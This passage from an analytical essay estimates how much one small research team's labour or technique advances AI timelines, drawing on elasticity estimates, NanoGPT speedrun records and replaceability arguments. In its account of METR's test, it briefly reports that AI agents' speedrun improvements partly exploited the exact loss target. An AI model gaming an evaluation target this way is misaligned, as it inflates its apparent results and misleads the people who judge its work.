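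Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, at 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes. They then replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, defined as its research compute divided by the compute it used for training. Because frontier models kept growing, the price of one such experiment rose faster than pay, and the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. σ cannot be negative in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

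The weakest point is the data on research compute. Whitfill and Wu took a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumes a constant number of near-frontier experiments, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

The first estimate also has problems. If raw compute were the right measure, adjusting for the size of frontier models should not have changed σ, but σ fell sharply. Calculating compute prices differently also lowered the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, which slightly favours a bottleneck. Whitfill and Wu do not claim to know which version is right, and their data provide no good reason to prefer one.

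*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) goes further and leaves labour out of its main model, where experimental compute is the only input to algorithmic research. This sets e to zero. The paper uses the model to forecast METR's time horizon, the length of software task that AI agents can complete with a given reliability. In the model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves that of the time horizon. Under OpenAI's spending projections, the model predicts that AI able to complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability will arrive seven years later than a simple extrapolation suggests.

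The main support for the model is that compute and time horizons both grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025. But OpenAI's staff also grew quickly, so a model in which labour plays a large role could fit the same data. Whitfill and colleagues present leaving out labour as a plausible simplification rather than a finding.

When an appendix adds labour back in, halving the growth of compute slows the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The appendix gives labour a weight of 0.67 and cites Ho and Whitfill, but their 0.67 is the weight of compute. Swapping the weights to correct this would bring the result closer to 50%.

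None of this shows that e is small, because an input that grows slowly contributes little to a trend even if each extra unit is valuable. In the appendix, OpenAI's staff grows 1.6-fold a year, much more slowly than its compute.

### Adding five people is not like doubling the workforce

Most of this dispute is about huge increases in labour, because the participants want to know what happens when AI does the research. The five-person team adds 0.05% to a field of 10,000, and for a change that small, it hardly matters how easily labour can replace compute. The table shows how research input changes when compute stays fixed and labour starts with a weight of one third.

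| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | 1% more labour | 900 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (people easily replace compute) | 0.33% more research input | about 157 times the research input |
| 1 | 0.33% more | 9.7 times |
| 0.5 (people replace compute poorly) | 0.33% more | 1.5 times |

Even if σ were 0.1, 1% more labour would speed up AI progress by 0.32%. The extra people would add nothing only if σ were exactly zero and compute were the scarce input.

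Answers about a 900-fold increase can therefore mislead someone estimating e for a small team. If σ is 0.5, the 1.5-fold gain in the last row implies an average elasticity of 0.06, but the correct figure for the next 1% of labour is 0.33. If σ is 2.58, the same method gives 0.74, which is far too high.

So for a small team, the important number is labour's current weight, which Ho and Whitfill infer from spending. A company that gained more from another dollar of compute than from another dollar of pay would move money into compute until the gains were equal, so each input's share of the research budget should match its weight. In 2024 OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute, which makes labour's share 41%. After adjusting for research staff, share-based pay and a broader definition of research, Ho and Whitfill put that share at about 25%.

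More recent spending gives a wide range for labour's share. If Anthropic spends $25 billion on compute for capability research, as the previous section assumed, its pay bill of $6.8 billion a year is 21% of combined spending on pay and compute. If three quarters of that compute goes into large training runs and we count only the rest, which goes into experiments, labour's share is 52%.

Budget shares could also understate the value of another good researcher, because a company can't always hire more people as good as the ones it has, even at very high pay. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that human labour could become the bottleneck if AI agents can do only some parts of research. On the other hand, a company that can't get enough chips would gain more from extra compute than its spending suggests.

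If a laboratory already has a backlog of experiments waiting for machines, five more researchers would not cause more experiments to run. Their proposals would help only by being better than the ones they displaced. How much this helps depends on how much proposals vary in value. Suppose a group has ten proposals and can run only the best. If the value of proposals is spread evenly between zero and some maximum, an eleventh proposal raises the expected value of the best by less than 1%. If instead a proposal twice as good is always four times as rare, it raises the expected value by about 5%. Since the eleventh proposal represents 10% more labour, e is about 0.08 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. One of Forethought's interviewees thought the value of experiments probably follows a pattern like the second.

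The effect also depends on the kind of labour. In Greenblatt's model from the previous section, labour has an exponent of 0.55. Suppose engineering accounts for 0.7 of labour's contribution, and choosing and interpreting experiments accounts for the rest. Engineers who worked twice as fast would then speed up software progress by a factor of 2^(0.55 × 0.7), or about 1.3, and AI progress as a whole would speed up by less. A team that supplied only engineering would have an e of about 0.39 instead of 0.55.

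λ is an average over the whole field as well. Five people who join a crowded topic will mostly repeat what others are doing, while five who work on a neglected one may repeat nothing. And since a λ below 1 already allows for duplicated work, an estimator who uses it should not make a second deduction for the same duplication.

### A working range

A low estimate of e is 0.2, from a λ of 0.6 and a labour weight of one third. A reasonable middle value is 0.4, from a λ of 0.8 and a labour weight of one half. An e of 0.8 requires a λ close to 1 and a labour weight of about 0.8, which would mean that researchers rarely duplicate one another's work and that good researchers are much scarcer than chips.

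The evidence fits the lower half of this range better. Forethought's range stops at 0.6, and the spending figures mostly suggest values below 0.4. But the spending method could miss a shortage of talent, and someone worried about speeding up AI has reason to keep a high value in the calculation. Values below 0.2 are possible, though an e of zero would require the slow company in the thought experiment to keep pace with the normal one.

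If e is 0.4, the five-person team's figure falls from 80 minutes to 32. Values of e from 0.2 to 0.8 give 16 to 64 minutes. All of these figures are still too high, because part of AI progress comes from hardware.

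## How much progress is one technique or paper worth?

Once the five-person team has a working method, an estimator can measure how much the method helps instead of assuming an average return on the team's effort. The usual measure is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the improvement from the method. If a method has a gain of 1.25, a developer without it needs 25% more training compute to do as well.

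### Measuring the gain

Researchers measure the gain in four steps:

1. They train a series of models with the current recipe, from small to large, and record each model's loss, its error in predicting text it has not seen.
2. They fit a curve that shows how loss falls as compute rises.
3. They train a model with the new technique and leave everything else unchanged.
4. They read off the curve how much compute the old recipe would need to reach the same loss, and divide that by the compute the new run used.

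Suppose a training run with the new technique needs 80 units of compute to reach the same loss that the old recipe reaches with 100. The technique then multiplies effective compute by 1.25. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, that equals about 35 days of progress, before any downward adjustments. Researchers can also estimate the gain with an ablation, in which they remove one component from a modern recipe and measure how much more compute it takes to reach the same loss.

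Small gains are hard to detect because loss falls slowly as compute grows. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which the part of the loss that training can remove fell in proportion to compute^−0.093, so ten times the compute removed only about a fifth of it. A technique that saves 1% of compute would lower it by less than a thousandth, and random variation between two runs of the same recipe can easily hide a change that small.

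### A few large gains and many small ones

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) fitted a statistical model to published results for more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023. It estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Over the whole period, that compounds to a roughly 22,000-fold gain in efficiency.

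Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which techniques produced this gain. They changed one component of a small Transformer at a time and measured the compute needed to reach a fixed loss. Common learning-rate schedules, which set how fast a model adjusts during training, made almost no difference. Better normalisation and better optimisers (the procedures that update a model's weights) helped more, but each improved compute efficiency less than twofold. Most techniques improved it less than 1.5-fold, although all had been successful enough to become standard.

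The gains also overlapped. The separate measurements multiply to 21.7, but all the changes together gave 7.9. A gain's worth in days is proportional to its logarithm, so the combination was worth only two thirds as many days as the separate measurements implied.

Neither total comes close to 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the difference to two changes whose benefits grow with scale. The first is the switch from the LSTM, an older network design, to the Transformer. The second is the "Chinchilla" rule of training a model of a given size on more data. At 2023 levels of compute, they estimate a 352-fold gain from the first and a 3.7-fold gain from the second. Together, these make up 88% of the gain they could account for, measured on a log scale.

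The exact multipliers are doubtful because they come from models with at most 29 million parameters, and the extrapolation to 2023 covers a more than millionfold increase in compute. A small error in the LSTM's curve would change the figure of 352 considerably. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had also looked for gains that grow with scale and judged them negligible. The experiments are better evidence on this point, because the effects of compute and publication date are hard to separate in the historical data, where both rose together.

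The gain from a technique therefore varies. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme model in which better algorithms add nothing until developers have enough compute to use them. Gains can also shrink as models get larger. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates that, with better data and better use of it, developers can match the smallest GPT-2 model using about a tenth of the original training text, but need between a quarter and a third to match the largest.

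The right scale for measuring an algorithmic gain depends on the question. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to show how a company might calculate its yearly gain. Its 2026 model uses 3 × 10^25 operations, and matching it with 2025 algorithms would take 10^26, so the gain is about threefold. Testing both years' algorithms at the 2025 scale instead gives a 2.5-fold gain. Davidson prefers the second figure for judging whether software could improve explosively on fixed hardware. Someone estimating a speed-up in timelines needs the gain at the scale frontier developers will use.

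A technique's measured gain also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues assume a gain of about twofold over an ordinary Transformer for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each piece of text. That gain stays constant from year to year, but when the baseline is an LSTM, the same models seem to improve by 63% a year because they keep getting bigger. A new method should be compared with the best current recipe, since that is what a developer would otherwise use.

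### How fast is software improving?

The conversion into days also depends on the rate of software progress, and published rates differ partly because they measure different things.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined public training recipes from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public datasets from each of those years. At their largest scale, newer data gave a 12-fold gain and newer recipes a 3.7-fold gain. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they imply about 1.9-fold progress a year. Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation implies 2.1-fold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* includes an estimate of 3.2-fold a year, based on the falling price of running open models at a fixed score on a science test, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware.

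Higher estimates rest on weaker evidence. *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) guesses 4.5-fold when gains from later stages of training are included, and less than threefold for loss alone. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for newer models that matched older ones with less compute. The yearly reductions in compute ranged from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold, but the paper calls the method "quite unreliable". Davidson has heard rumours of tenfold yearly gains inside companies.

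The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year. Multiplying this by each software rate gives a growth rate for effective compute.

| Source of the rate | Software progress per year | Days gained from a 1% improvement |
|---|---|---|
| *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, small models | 1.6-fold | 1.7 |
| Patel and Han | 1.9-fold | 1.6 |
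| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | 1.5 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2.8-fold | 1.4 |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, inference prices | 3.2-fold | 1.3 |
| *What's going on with AI progress and trends* | 4.5-fold | 1.2 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, median | 10-fold | 0.9 |

The number of days varies less than twofold across the table, so an estimator need not settle this dispute before valuing a technique.

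Choosing the wrong measure of improvement can cause much larger errors. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's loss record and pointed out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little on OpenAI's loss record. It concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later training and from reasoning models, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. The record has weaknesses, including a small set of test text and possible distortion from changes in how models split text into pieces. But an estimator who relied on loss alone would have valued most of the work on later training and reasoning models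 at zero.

The example team's method would have the same problem, because it makes models more reliable after pretraining. The estimator should measure the method's effect on reliability tests, then estimate how much more compute the old recipe would need to match the score. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate of this kind for reasoning models, which found that reasoning improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would, though it also makes the models more expensive to run.

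### A public record of small gains

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public competition to train a small language model, with 124 million parameters, to a set loss as fast as possible. Contributors use eight Nvidia H100 chips and a fixed dataset. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up.

The average record made training about 4.6% faster, but early records brought much larger gains than later ones. From the 19th record to the 82nd, set in April 2026, the average gain was about 1.3%, and no record gained more than 8%. At the frontier, a 1.3% gain would be worth about two days if it carried over in full. The top ten of the 38 contributors were responsible for 90% of the total speed-up.

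People who set speedrun records did not always come up with the ideas behind them. One contributor made training 30% faster mainly by switching to a newly released software library. Ideas taken directly from elsewhere account for a 6.7-fold speed-up, adaptations of existing work for 3-fold, and ideas invented in the speedrun for 1.6-fold. Anyone who credits the contributor with the full 30% can't also credit it to the people who wrote the library.

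Some of the inventions have spread. The best known is Muon, an optimiser introduced in the third record and later used by the developers of the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* finds that the speedrun's methods give similar gains at 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, though the gains are slightly larger in the smaller models. Frontier models are far larger than either, and Keller Jordan, who founded the competition, has said that some of the tricks are unlikely to scale. Many of them are adjustments to settings that happen to suit one size of model.

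### What does a 1% gain cost?

In July 2026 METR estimated the cost of improving the speedrun record and compared human researchers with AI agents. Its measure, the expenditure horizon, is the budget at which an agent and a human researcher would achieve the same improvement. The agent does better on smaller budgets, and the human does better on larger ones.

To estimate the labor cost, METR interviewed two contributors who had set 25 records between them. They reported that six of those records took an average of 24 hours each and together produced a 9.8% improvement. METR also had an AI model estimate the work behind every record from its code and discussion, then raised those estimates because they were lower than the contributors' figures. Its final estimate was about 16 hours of work for a 1% improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

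The true cost could easily be higher. One of the two people had spent about 500 more hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas. Spread over that person's 18 records, this adds about 28 hours to each, which is more than the direct work took. The estimate also excludes the work behind the papers that contributors borrowed from. METR repeated its comparison with prices from $1,000 to $10,000 for a 1% improvement.

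METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve the 78th record. When it reran their solutions many times, the apparent progress of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared. GPT-5.5 had made training about 1% faster, with an expenditure horizon of $2,300, and Claude Opus 4.8 had made it about 1.5% faster, with a horizon of $3,300. The competition's maintainer would have accepted only 50 to 60% of their speed-up, because some changes exploited the exact loss target.

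Brute-force search can cost more. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents used about 14,000 hours on H200 chips to cut the steps in a related competition from 2,990 to 2,930, or 2%. At an assumed $3 an hour, the computing alone cost about $21,000 per 1% reduction, although the company used idle machines.

If $2,500 bought a 1% gain at the frontier, the example team's annual budget of $1.1 million would buy 440 such gains. Compounded, they would make training about 80 times as efficient and bring AI forward by almost two years, which is absurd.

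We can estimate a more realistic price for a 1% gain from the whole field. Ten thousand people at Anthropic's average pay would cost about $13 billion a year. If software progress is 2.1-fold a year, that is the same as 75 successive gains of 1%, so each costs about $170 million in pay. If progress is 4.5-fold, each costs about $86 million. These are averages, and they include duplicated work at several companies, but they are still tens of thousands of times the speedrun price.

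Much of the difference comes from testing. A speedrun contributor can try an idea in about 90 seconds, while a lab has to check whether it still works in a huge model alongside the rest of the training recipe. The speedrun figure therefore covers only finding a trick for a tiny model, and most such tricks will never affect a frontier model.

### Will a frontier laboratory use it?

A measured gain speeds up AI timelines only if a leading developer adopts the technique because of the team's work, and the developer may already have something equivalent. Outsiders can rarely check this because companies guard such details, as Anthropic did when it cut METR's assessment. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, explains that OpenAI hesitated to publish even its loss figures because they give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models algorithmic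 improvements as benefiting every developer, but concedes that a frontier company may keep its own improvements from spreading.

The speedrun gives a rough starting estimate of about 5% for the chance that a new technique is adopted in frontier-scale models. About 20 of its first 77 records rested on ideas invented there, and of those ideas, only Muon has clearly reached models of that scale. The true share could be higher, because the leading American companies don't publish their training recipes and may be using other speedrun inventions. But the chance for an ordinary paper is probably lower, because these inventions had all beaten a heavily optimised public record and most papers' techniques haven't been tested that way.

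A gain that holds at three or four model sizes is much more promising than one measured at a single size, and the estimate should rise further if another group has reproduced the result or the developer of a large open model has used it. A method that needs only a few changed lines of code should also get a higher estimate than one that requires new infrastructure, because it is easier to try. Publication matters less than one might expect, because many of the improvements described in *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* had appeared only in the competition's code repository, where any laboratory could still read them.

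Laboratories can also reject a good technique because it looks weak in small tests. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some algorithms make small models worse but large ones better. An outside team can't easily demonstrate such a gain, and a laboratory has little reason to pay for the large run that would reveal it.

The effect on timelines also depends on who adopts the technique and when. If only a company two years behind the leader uses it, the first AI to reach the milestone arrives no earlier. A pretraining method may have to wait for the next large run, and gw suspects OpenAI has a two-year backlog. Developers can add a method for later training stages, like the example team's, without waiting for a new pretrained model.

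Suppose tests show that the team's method has a compute-equivalent gain of 2%, which would be worth 3.1 days. The method may overlap with private techniques that the team could not include in its baseline. Using the two-thirds figure from Gundlach and colleagues' experiments as a stand-in for the share of the gain that remains after this overlap leaves 2.1 days. If there is a 10% chance that the leading developer adopts the method from the team, the expected head start is about five hours. It would be one hour if the chance were 2%, and 15 hours if it were 30%. The 10% already accounts for equivalent methods that the developer has today, so the remaining discount for other people's work should cover only what they would have produced later.

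### Papers without a measurable gain

This method requires one training run with the technique and one without it, and some of the most useful work in AI doesn't allow that comparison. Patel and Han argue that many model improvements mattered mainly because they made larger amounts of compute usable, by keeping big training runs stable or fitting them into memory. Such a technique may show almost no gain at a small scale, where the old recipe also works, and its gain can't be measured at a large scale because the old recipe fails there and provides no baseline.

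A similar difficulty arises when a technique gives a model a new kind of ability. Perhaps no amount of extra pretraining would make a raw language model follow instructions as reliably as one trained on examples of instructions. The compute-equivalent gain would then have no finite value, because the old recipe could never reach the new score.

Conceptual papers are even harder to value. The Chinchilla rule was an idea about how to divide compute, and researchers can measure its gain because developers could apply it directly. A paper that explains why models give unreliable answers may change nothing until other people build methods on it. One late speedrun record combined a 2017 idea about storing word representations with newer work from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek. Researchers can measure the gain from the combination by removing that component. But no experiment can divide the gain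 among the 2017 paper, DeepSeek and the person who combined them, and giving each full credit would count it three times.

If the five-person team had published only such an explanation, an estimator could still use the labour route. Alternatively, they could estimate how much later other researchers would have reached the same idea, and how much work couldn't proceed without it.

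## Would someone else have done it, and how soon?

The technique route's five-hour estimate for the five-person team's method depends on the assumption that nobody else would have come up with an equivalent before the milestone arrives. That is a strong assumption in a field of 10,000 people. A replaceability discount reduces the estimate to account for work that others would have done anyway, now or later.

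A contribution can be replaceable in three ways, and each needs a different calculation. If another person would have filled the same job, the contribution is the difference between what the two people would do in it, plus whatever the displaced person does instead. If another group would have found the same idea, the contribution is the idea's value multiplied by the chance that nobody else would have found it by the arrival date. If a different method would have served the same purpose, only the original method's advantage over it counts.

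### Another person in the same job

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours made replaceability one of its key ideas when it started. A surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations seems to save 100 lives, but someone else would probably have taken the job and saved many of the same patients. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), 80,000 Hours kept this argument but apologised for how it had sometimes used it. It had initially suggested that a person's direct impact in a job is typically near zero.

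The argument shows that a person's true effect is smaller than it looks, but not how much smaller. That depends on whether the employer would otherwise have left the post empty, how much better the top candidate is than the next, and the effects of whatever the person who would have had the job does instead.

Hiring a researcher can add more to the field than it adds to the company that hires them. Suppose a researcher with a yearly output of 1.0 takes a job at an AI company. The candidate who would otherwise have been hired, with an output of 0.9, goes to a second company and takes a job from someone at 0.8. That person takes a job at a third company from someone at 0.7, who leaves AI. Each company gains 0.1, so the field gains 0.3, the difference between the person who joined and the person who left. If the chain had ended in a job that would otherwise have stayed empty, nobody would have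 left and the field would have gained the full 1.0.

80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) simulated random applicant pools in a spreadsheet to estimate how much better the top candidate is than the next. When ability followed a normal distribution, as height roughly does, the gap between the top two shrank as the pool grew and levelled out at about 0.3 standard deviations. When ability followed a log-normal distribution, in which a few people are many times better than the rest, the gap grew with the number of applicants, so more competition for a job made the top candidate harder to replace.

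These results give very different discounts. If ability is normally distributed and one standard deviation is 20% of the average employee's output, the best of 100 applicants produces about 1.5 times the average, and the runner-up produces only 4% less than the best. If ability is instead log-normal and the best of 500 researchers produces 6.25 times as much as the median, a factor taken from Kokotajlo and Lifland's survey, the runner-up would typically produce about five sixths as much as the best. The best candidate would then add about a sixth of their output, roughly four times the share in the normal case.

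Most people who join a frontier company aren't the best applicant for a single post. In the log-normal spreadsheet, the gap between the tenth and eleventh candidates was a twentieth of the gap between the top two, so a company that hires ten people at once loses little if the tenth declines. Employers also misjudge applicants, which narrows the real gap further.

It matters more whether the company has a fixed number of posts. If it does, a new hire takes a place that someone else would have filled, but this doesn't happen if the company hires everyone who clears a certain standard. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* leans towards the second view, because high salaries and fast hiring suggest that the companies are short of talent, so an extra able person increases the amount of work that gets done. It adds that replaceability is usually too hard to model to be given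 much weight.

High salaries are weaker evidence than this suggests, because companies also pay them to poach people from one another, and a researcher who moves between frontier companies adds little to the field. Still, I would not apply a large discount to someone who enters AI research from outside it. Even a discount of one half would change the estimate less than assuming a field of 10,000 people instead of 1,000.

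The example team created its own posts, so nobody else was in line for them. Its members would have done something else with the year, though, and the estimate should allow for that. Take the earlier relevance of 0.3, which with a labour elasticity of 0.4 gave 32 minutes. If one of the five would otherwise have done full-time capability research at a frontier company, and the other four would have left AI, the average relevance of their alternatives is 0.2. The team's net effect is then about 11 minutes. If two of the five would have gone to frontier companies, the average is 0.4, and the team *delayed* AI by about 11 minutes. (Both figures assume that the companies would not have filled those posts with other people.)

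### Whole organisations

The same question is harder to answer for a company than for a person. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith explains a decision to join the company and help design Claude's character. As part of the case, Carlsmith compares today's AI landscape with one in which Anthropic doesn't exist, and feels worse about the second. In footnotes, Carlsmith warns that the comparison requires imagining what all of Anthropic's current staff might be doing instead, and that it might mislead because the safety researchers concentrated there could have been more useful spread out.

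Carlsmith is judging whether Anthropic is good for the world, a much broader question, but the warning applies directly to timelines. Suppose a company employs a fifth of all frontier researchers. Without the company and its staff, the field would have 20% less labour, which at an elasticity of 0.4 would slow software progress by about 8%. If three quarters of the staff would otherwise have worked for rivals, the field would lose only 5% of its labour and software progress would slow by about 2%.

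A company also changes what its rivals do. Critics of frontier companies distrust the claim that others would have done the same thing anyway, because accepting it requires too much certainty about something nobody can observe. One more serious competitor can show investors that competition is possible, draw in other competitors and push existing ones to release products sooner. One estimate of ChatGPT's effect depends on this judgement. Defenders reply that with many companies competing, each would feel the pressure whether or not any particular one existed. Their point is stronger now than when two or three companies were far ahead. An early entrant's effect on rivals could easily have been larger than its own staff's contribution, and an estimator who considers only where those staff would otherwise have worked would miss it.

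How easily a researcher could be replaced also depends on when they worked. Before ChatGPT, few machine-learning researchers took human-level AI seriously, and many of those who did belonged to the safety community. Some members of that community now think they were hard to replace then and helped create the leading companies, but that one more convert today would make little difference. Others think that most researchers who now talk about human-level AI do so because it has become respectable, and that people who work out for themselves what comes next are still rare. Neither side has measured this, but both agree that the safety community had a large effect in the early years, so a discount for replaceability estimated from today's crowded field would be wrong for work done in 2018.

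### Another group with the same idea

For an idea, the estimator needs to know how long the rest of the field would have taken to find it. A simple model treats rediscovery as equally likely in every month. If it would take m years on average and the milestone is T years away, then:

chance that the idea is still missing at the arrival date = exp(−T/m)

If rediscovery takes one year on average, the chance of it happening in any given month is about one in twelve. The chance that it doesn't happen in 36 months is then (11/12)^36, or 4.4%, which is close to the 5% from the formula.

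| Average time to rediscovery | Milestone 1 year away | Milestone 3 years away | Milestone 10 years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 14% | 0.25% | practically zero |
| 1 year | 37% | 5% | 0.005% |
| 3 years | 72% | 37% | 4% |

For a milestone three years away, the team's five-hour speedup shrinks to 45 seconds if rediscovery takes six months on average, 15 minutes if it takes a year, and just under two hours if it takes three years. When the milestone is closer, other researchers are less likely to rediscover the idea in time, but the idea also has less time to reach a frontier model.

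The 45-second estimate assumes that the six-month average is certain. Suppose instead that the estimator is 90% confident in that average but allows a 10% chance that the idea is obscure and would take ten years on average. The chance that it would still be missing after three years is then 0.9 × 0.25% + 0.1 × 74%, or 7.6%. That is about thirty times the earlier chance, and it raises the estimate from 45 seconds to about 23 minutes. Nearly all of the expected effect comes from the possibility that the estimator has misjudged how obvious the idea was.

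*Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* rejects the excuse that someone else would soon have done the same work, because research is not an efficient market and an idea that seems obvious to one person may not occur to others. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Although the trick was easy to try, a small circle of people around the text game AI Dungeon knew it for a few years before it became widely known. Companies began training models to reason this way once it was public.

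A few years is a long time for a trick so useful and easy to try, but I would not use it as the typical figure today. The models of that period were weaker, which hid some of the trick's value. The essay attributes the delay to the small number of researchers at the cutting edge and the lack of commercial pressure before ChatGPT, and both have changed. AI agents can also now search through many small variations without a person having to think of each one. Adding more groups shortens the wait quickly. If three groups search independently and each would need three years on average to find an idea, the first of them finds it after one year on average.

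An idea can save much less time than others would have needed to rediscover it. Under the same essay, a commenter points out that if capabilities grow exponentially, a contribution shortens timelines by however long the rest of the field would need to make *an equal amount of progress* by any means. Even if nobody else would have found the team's method for three years, AI without it would have been only 2.1 days behind, because the rest of the field needs only that long to make as much progress in other ways.

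A further problem arises when several groups reason in the same way. If two teams finish the same method in the same week, each can truthfully claim that it made almost no difference, since the other would have supplied the method anyway. Yet without both teams, the method would have been missing. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* objects that safety researchers' small accelerations would add up if all of them excused themselves on these grounds. Individual speed-ups therefore don't have to sum to the speed-up from a whole community. Someone deciding whether to publish one paper should ask what happens without that paper, while a funder setting a policy for fifty teams should ask what happens without all fifty.

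### The labour that rediscovery would have cost

Even an idea that others would certainly have found speeds up AI a little, because they can spend the time they would have needed to find it on other work. Suppose the leading developer uses the team's method and would otherwise have spent 1.5 person-years working it out, which equals the relevant part of the team's year (five people × 0.3). In a field of 10,000 people with an elasticity of 0.4, saving that time brings AI forward by 32 minutes, before accounting for hardware's contribution to progress.

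The labour route already accounts for what others would have done, because it values work at what the field would have produced with the same amount of labour. An estimator should therefore apply the rediscovery discount, which subtracts credit for ideas that others would have found, only in the technique route.

The saving can be much bigger if the idea was hard to find. If a field of 10,000 people makes about 75 gains of 1% a year, as estimated earlier, each gain takes about 134 person-years. After the deduction for overlap with private techniques, the team's method is worth about 1.3%, so replacing it would take about 180 person-years at that rate. Freeing that much labour speeds up a year of software progress by about 0.7%, which is 0.4 times the value of the method itself. So a method worth 2.1 days is still worth about 20 hours if the leading developer adopts it and would otherwise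 have had to rediscover it with average effort. With a 10% chance of adoption, the expected value is two hours.

In general, if someone else would certainly have found an idea later, the fraction of its value that remains equals the labour elasticity, provided that rediscovery would have taken as much labour as the average advance of the same size. A method that five people found in a year could take others 180 person-years to rediscover, because the total includes all the failed attempts and the five people may have been lucky. A simple trick that several laboratories were about to try would save almost no labour.

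The saving also depends on publication. If three companies would each have found the method in secret, a public paper saves all three the work, though it saves them very little if each repeats the whole investigation before believing the result.

### A different method for the same purpose

Without the team's method, a developer could still make language models more reliable by running a model several times and keeping the most common answer, cleaning up its training data, or waiting for a larger model. If the team's method saves 2% of training compute and the best alternative would have saved 1.5%, only about a quarter of the head start depends on the team.

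Ablations usually don't account for substitutes. If the removed component had never existed, researchers would have noticed the weakness and worked on it another way. The measured loss therefore overstates the long-run loss, especially for techniques that solve an obvious problem.

Substitutes also shorten the wait in the rediscovery model. Suppose others would need three years on average to find the same method and a year and a half to find something equally good. The yearly rates add (1/3 + 2/3 = 1), so one of the two appears after one year on average. With a milestone three years away, counting substitutes lowers the chance that developers would still have no such method by then from 37% to 5%. When people estimate how replaceable their own idea was, they usually ask who else was working on it. They may not think to ask who was taking a quite different approach to the same problem.

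### When a leading scientist dies

Evidence about replacement is scarce because nobody removes researchers from a field at random, though sudden deaths come fairly close. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), by Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, studies eminent life scientists who died early. According to *Limited Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Forecasts Collapse* (2023), which reuses their data, each subfield that lost an eminent scientist is compared with similar subfields that did not, matched on features such as the scientists' ages, team sizes and long-run citations. The difference between the two groups after the death estimates the effect of losing that scientist.

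After the star died, long-time collaborators contributed less, and people who had never worked with the star contributed notably more. According to *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024), the newcomers often brought different scientific approaches, attracted a disproportionate number of citations and took the field in new directions. Citations to the affected subfields rose. *The Social Abduction of Science* (2021) interprets the result as a fall in barriers that had made it hard for relevant outside ideas to enter the field while the star was alive.

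On this evidence, the quantity of work seems highly replaceable. But the newcomers did not simply continue the star's programme, so a particular line of research could stop even while its subfield flourished. For AI timelines, this suggests discounting a person's general contribution to progress more heavily than the specific idea they would have had next.

*Don't follow the leader* (2023) reports similar evidence from physics papers. Researchers closest to a superstar received more citations but showed the lowest potential for innovation, possibly because they were elaborating the star's ideas. Losing one of them might harm a field less than their citation counts suggest.

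I would be very cautious about applying any of this to a five-person AI team. The scientists who died were prominent enough to have hindered others, which a small team rarely is. Citations measure attention from other scientists, so a burst of well-cited papers need not mean faster progress. A dead scientist's published ideas also remain available, so the studies show what happens when a field loses future work, whereas the rediscovery model describes what happens when it loses an idea. Academic newcomers may also take years to establish themselves, while an AI milestone might be three years away.

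Cases where two groups reach the same result independently would give more direct evidence on rediscovery. The gap between their finishing dates shows how much longer the field would have waited without the first group. But these gaps would make ideas look more replaceable than they are, because other groups usually stop looking for a result once someone has published it, and so the longest waits never appear in the record.

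### Capabilities that companies neglect

In 2026 safety researchers argued about a plan to make AI systems better at philosophy and other conceptual reasoning, so that the systems could help with alignment research. The plan depends heavily on replaceability, and critics worry that it would speed up AI in general.

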